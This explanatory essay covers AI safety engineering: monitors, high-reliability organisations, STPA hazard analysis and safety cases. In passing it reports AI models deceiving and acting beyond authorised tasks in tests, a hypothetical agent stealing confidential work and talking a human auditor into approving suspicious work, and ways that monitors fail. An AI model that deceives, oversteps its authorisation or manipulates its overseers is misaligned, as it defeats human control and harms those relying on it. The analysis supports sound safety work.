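Developers surround their models with filters, monitors and automatic shutdowns. Maas thinks Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to all of these, and people trust automatic systems too readily. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air defence systems shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them. Maas blames this partly on operators who had got used to approving whatever the system proposed.

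Tools that explain what an AI is doing can have the same drawback. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a convincing but false reason. They compare this with Three Mile Island, where conflicting readings from two gauges added to the confusion.

A monitor that is itself a language model has no specification either. Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model against the effects of learning to cheat, but their attempt left it more misaligned, although the model had passed every test of its opinions beforehand.

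But many of the best safeguards for AI remove something from the system instead of adding a new part. An agent without a key to the live database cannot delete it, no matter what the agent has misunderstood. Where an AI controls something dangerous, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend conventional protection that contains no AI, such as the barriers around a welding robot. The arithmetic of the cooling pumps suggests that a first monitor is probably worth the complexity it adds, but a fifth that resembles the other four may not be.

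### Can organisations catch AI failures in time?

AI researchers have drawn on high-reliability theory since at least 2018. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in dangerous work, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. He wanted AI systems to monitor their own behaviour and that of the people around them for anomalies, including overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to stop work.

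Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. At 15 public events, the system led them to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for every correct one. A police force could manage these errors if staff checked each alarm carefully, but an American officer with the same software in a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, would have no time to check.

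His proposal that AI should be able to halt operations works only if halting is safe. Halting is safe for a system that searches a crowd for faces, but much less so for one that is landing an aircraft. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest that if people cannot take an AI offline without causing harm, its owner should maintain a backup that does not use AI.

Before release, a developer can nearly always take the safe action of not releasing the model. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI did not have to understand the cause to act. Like the sailor who can stop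 a landing, it could make a safe choice even if the alarm turned out to be mistaken.

This is a good example of early detection, but the tests looked for known kinds of misbehaviour, so the case does not show that OpenAI would catch a new kind. Holding back a release also does not protect the public from harm a model does before then. The Claude models did such harm when they reached real systems during safety tests.

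Kroll and colleagues think the greater danger is that organisations will detect a problem and carry on. They say people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger but did not act, and they call it a misconception that these disasters came from interactions nobody could foresee. Their case is strong for Challenger, where engineers had warned about launching in the cold. Their account of Chernobyl is less consistent, because they also use it as an example of parts that worked as designed but interacted in an unforeseen way. They also chose famous disasters, which leaves out similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

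Their best example of a remedy comes from large internet companies, which call it site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A service that should work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, its engineers can insist on delaying new features until the service is stable again. The delay is easier to defend because managers agreed to the limit before there was pressure to launch. They can still overrule the engineers, but the rules deliberately make this difficult.

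A budget works for failures that are frequent and tolerable. Nobody can allow 43 minutes a month of a failure that could kill thousands of people, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineering has a stricter aim than reliability engineering. But an AI company could use the same principle by deciding, before it trains a model, which test results will stop the model's release.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that AI development now shows what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalisation of deviance" at NASA before the Challenger disaster, where people repeatedly broke a safety rule without harm and came to regard this as normal. OpenAI's decision is only one piece of evidence against this. To judge whether a company's standards are slipping, outsiders would need to know how often its models have fallen short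 of them and how many of those models it released anyway.

### Can STPA find the hazards of an AI system?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends traditional risk management for harms that follow a linear path and STPA for harms that arise from interactions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly separates harms that match the fault, as when a model produces false statements and people believe them, from what it calls system failures, in which the harm does not match the fault or comes from several parts together. Choosing a method this way is difficult because an analyst has to know about an interaction before classing the risk as one that needs STPA.

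STPA's strength is that it includes the people and organisations around a machine. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that healthcare providers in the United States used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients there spend far less on treatment for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this. Examining the model alone would not have revealed the problem, which lay in the relation between the model and the society that produced its data.

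The most detailed application to advanced AI is Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He analysed a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for research without knowing whether it can trust it. The loss he studied was the theft of the company's confidential work. Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for the same situation, based on monitoring programs and a human auditor.

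Mylius drew the control structure, including the developers, the monitors and the auditor, and asked how each command could be unsafe. He then followed four unsafe commands back to possible causes. These included some that the earlier sketch had not made explicit:

- **Organisational:** The security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the team lacks the authority to insist.
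- **Human:** The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- **Feedback:** A command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nothing checks whether it worked.

These findings are useful, and a search for faulty parts could easily have missed the first two. But the comparison was not fair, because the earlier sketch was never meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also reports a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects that would probably have led to at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of a service, not an AI model.

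The analysis covered the agent in use, but not its training or the inner workings of the model. The system was imaginary, so nobody could check the results against real incidents. Mylius assumed that earlier work on threats had already produced the list of 18 hazards, and he followed only one of them through. STPA therefore helped to explain how a known hazard could arise, but the study gives little evidence about whether STPA would find an unknown one.

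A deeper limitation comes from Leveson's requirement that a controller have an accurate process model. Dobbe adds that where AI does some of the controlling, the person in charge also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The engineers who analysed the emergency pump could work out when its controls would close a valve, because the rule was in the design. For a trained network, an analyst can write that the agent might take an unsafe action because of something it learned, but this doesn't identify the circumstances in which it would do so. Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect system safety methods to transfer easily to AI.

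Analysts can partly avoid this problem by assuming the worst. In Mylius's scenario, they treat the agent as possibly hostile and ask what would stop it, so they do not have to forecast what it will do. The company may then have to restrict the agent more than necessary. Analysts also still need to know what the agent is able to do, which is uncertain for each new model.

### What can developers claim about their hazard lists?

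A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and AI developers have recently adopted it. Every safety case depends on a list of hazards, so it includes at least an implicit claim that the list is complete.

Mylius found in 2025 that some leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that their list of hazards has no important gaps. That is reasonable, although a systematic method cannot guarantee this either. He also shows how to build a safety case from an STPA, so that each claim traces back to a loss, a hazard and an unsafe command. This makes omissions further down the chain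 easier to spot, but if the analysis identifies 18 hazards and misses another, even perfect tracing from those 18 will not reveal it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have used safety cases. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. They also criticise a published example that uses test results, without any reasoning, to support the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack. A claim of no risk is about as strong as a completeness claim can be, and a finite set of tests cannot establish it.

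More careful claims include explicit limits. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that a typical safety case will leave some doubt even when the evidence for most of it is very good. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They examine the claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, and they do not think the evidence yet supports it.

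Reaching 95% confidence in the claim through trials alone would take about 30,000 three-month deployments, all without harm. Many copies could run at once, but they would share the same faults and perhaps the same customers, so they would not count as independent trials. Most of the support would have to come from reasoning about the system, and that reasoning could be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues therefore also want the person who approves a system to record what they do not understand about it and whether that matters. They designed tests of understanding in which this person has to explain the system, predict what it will do and challenge the argument for its safety, but they have not yet tried these tests on anyone. The record would at least prevent a decision-maker from treating a long document, perhaps one an AI wrote, as proof that somebody understands the system.

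A developer can honestly claim that it searched for hazards with a stated method, in a stated version of the model, for stated uses and a limited time. It could claim more if it checked its earlier hazard lists against later incidents. If 45 of the past year's 50 incidents had been on the list beforehand, one in ten was not. Next year's incidents might be different, and the worst ones might be the hardest to foresee, but that figure would be better evidence of how complete the list is than the number of hazards on it.
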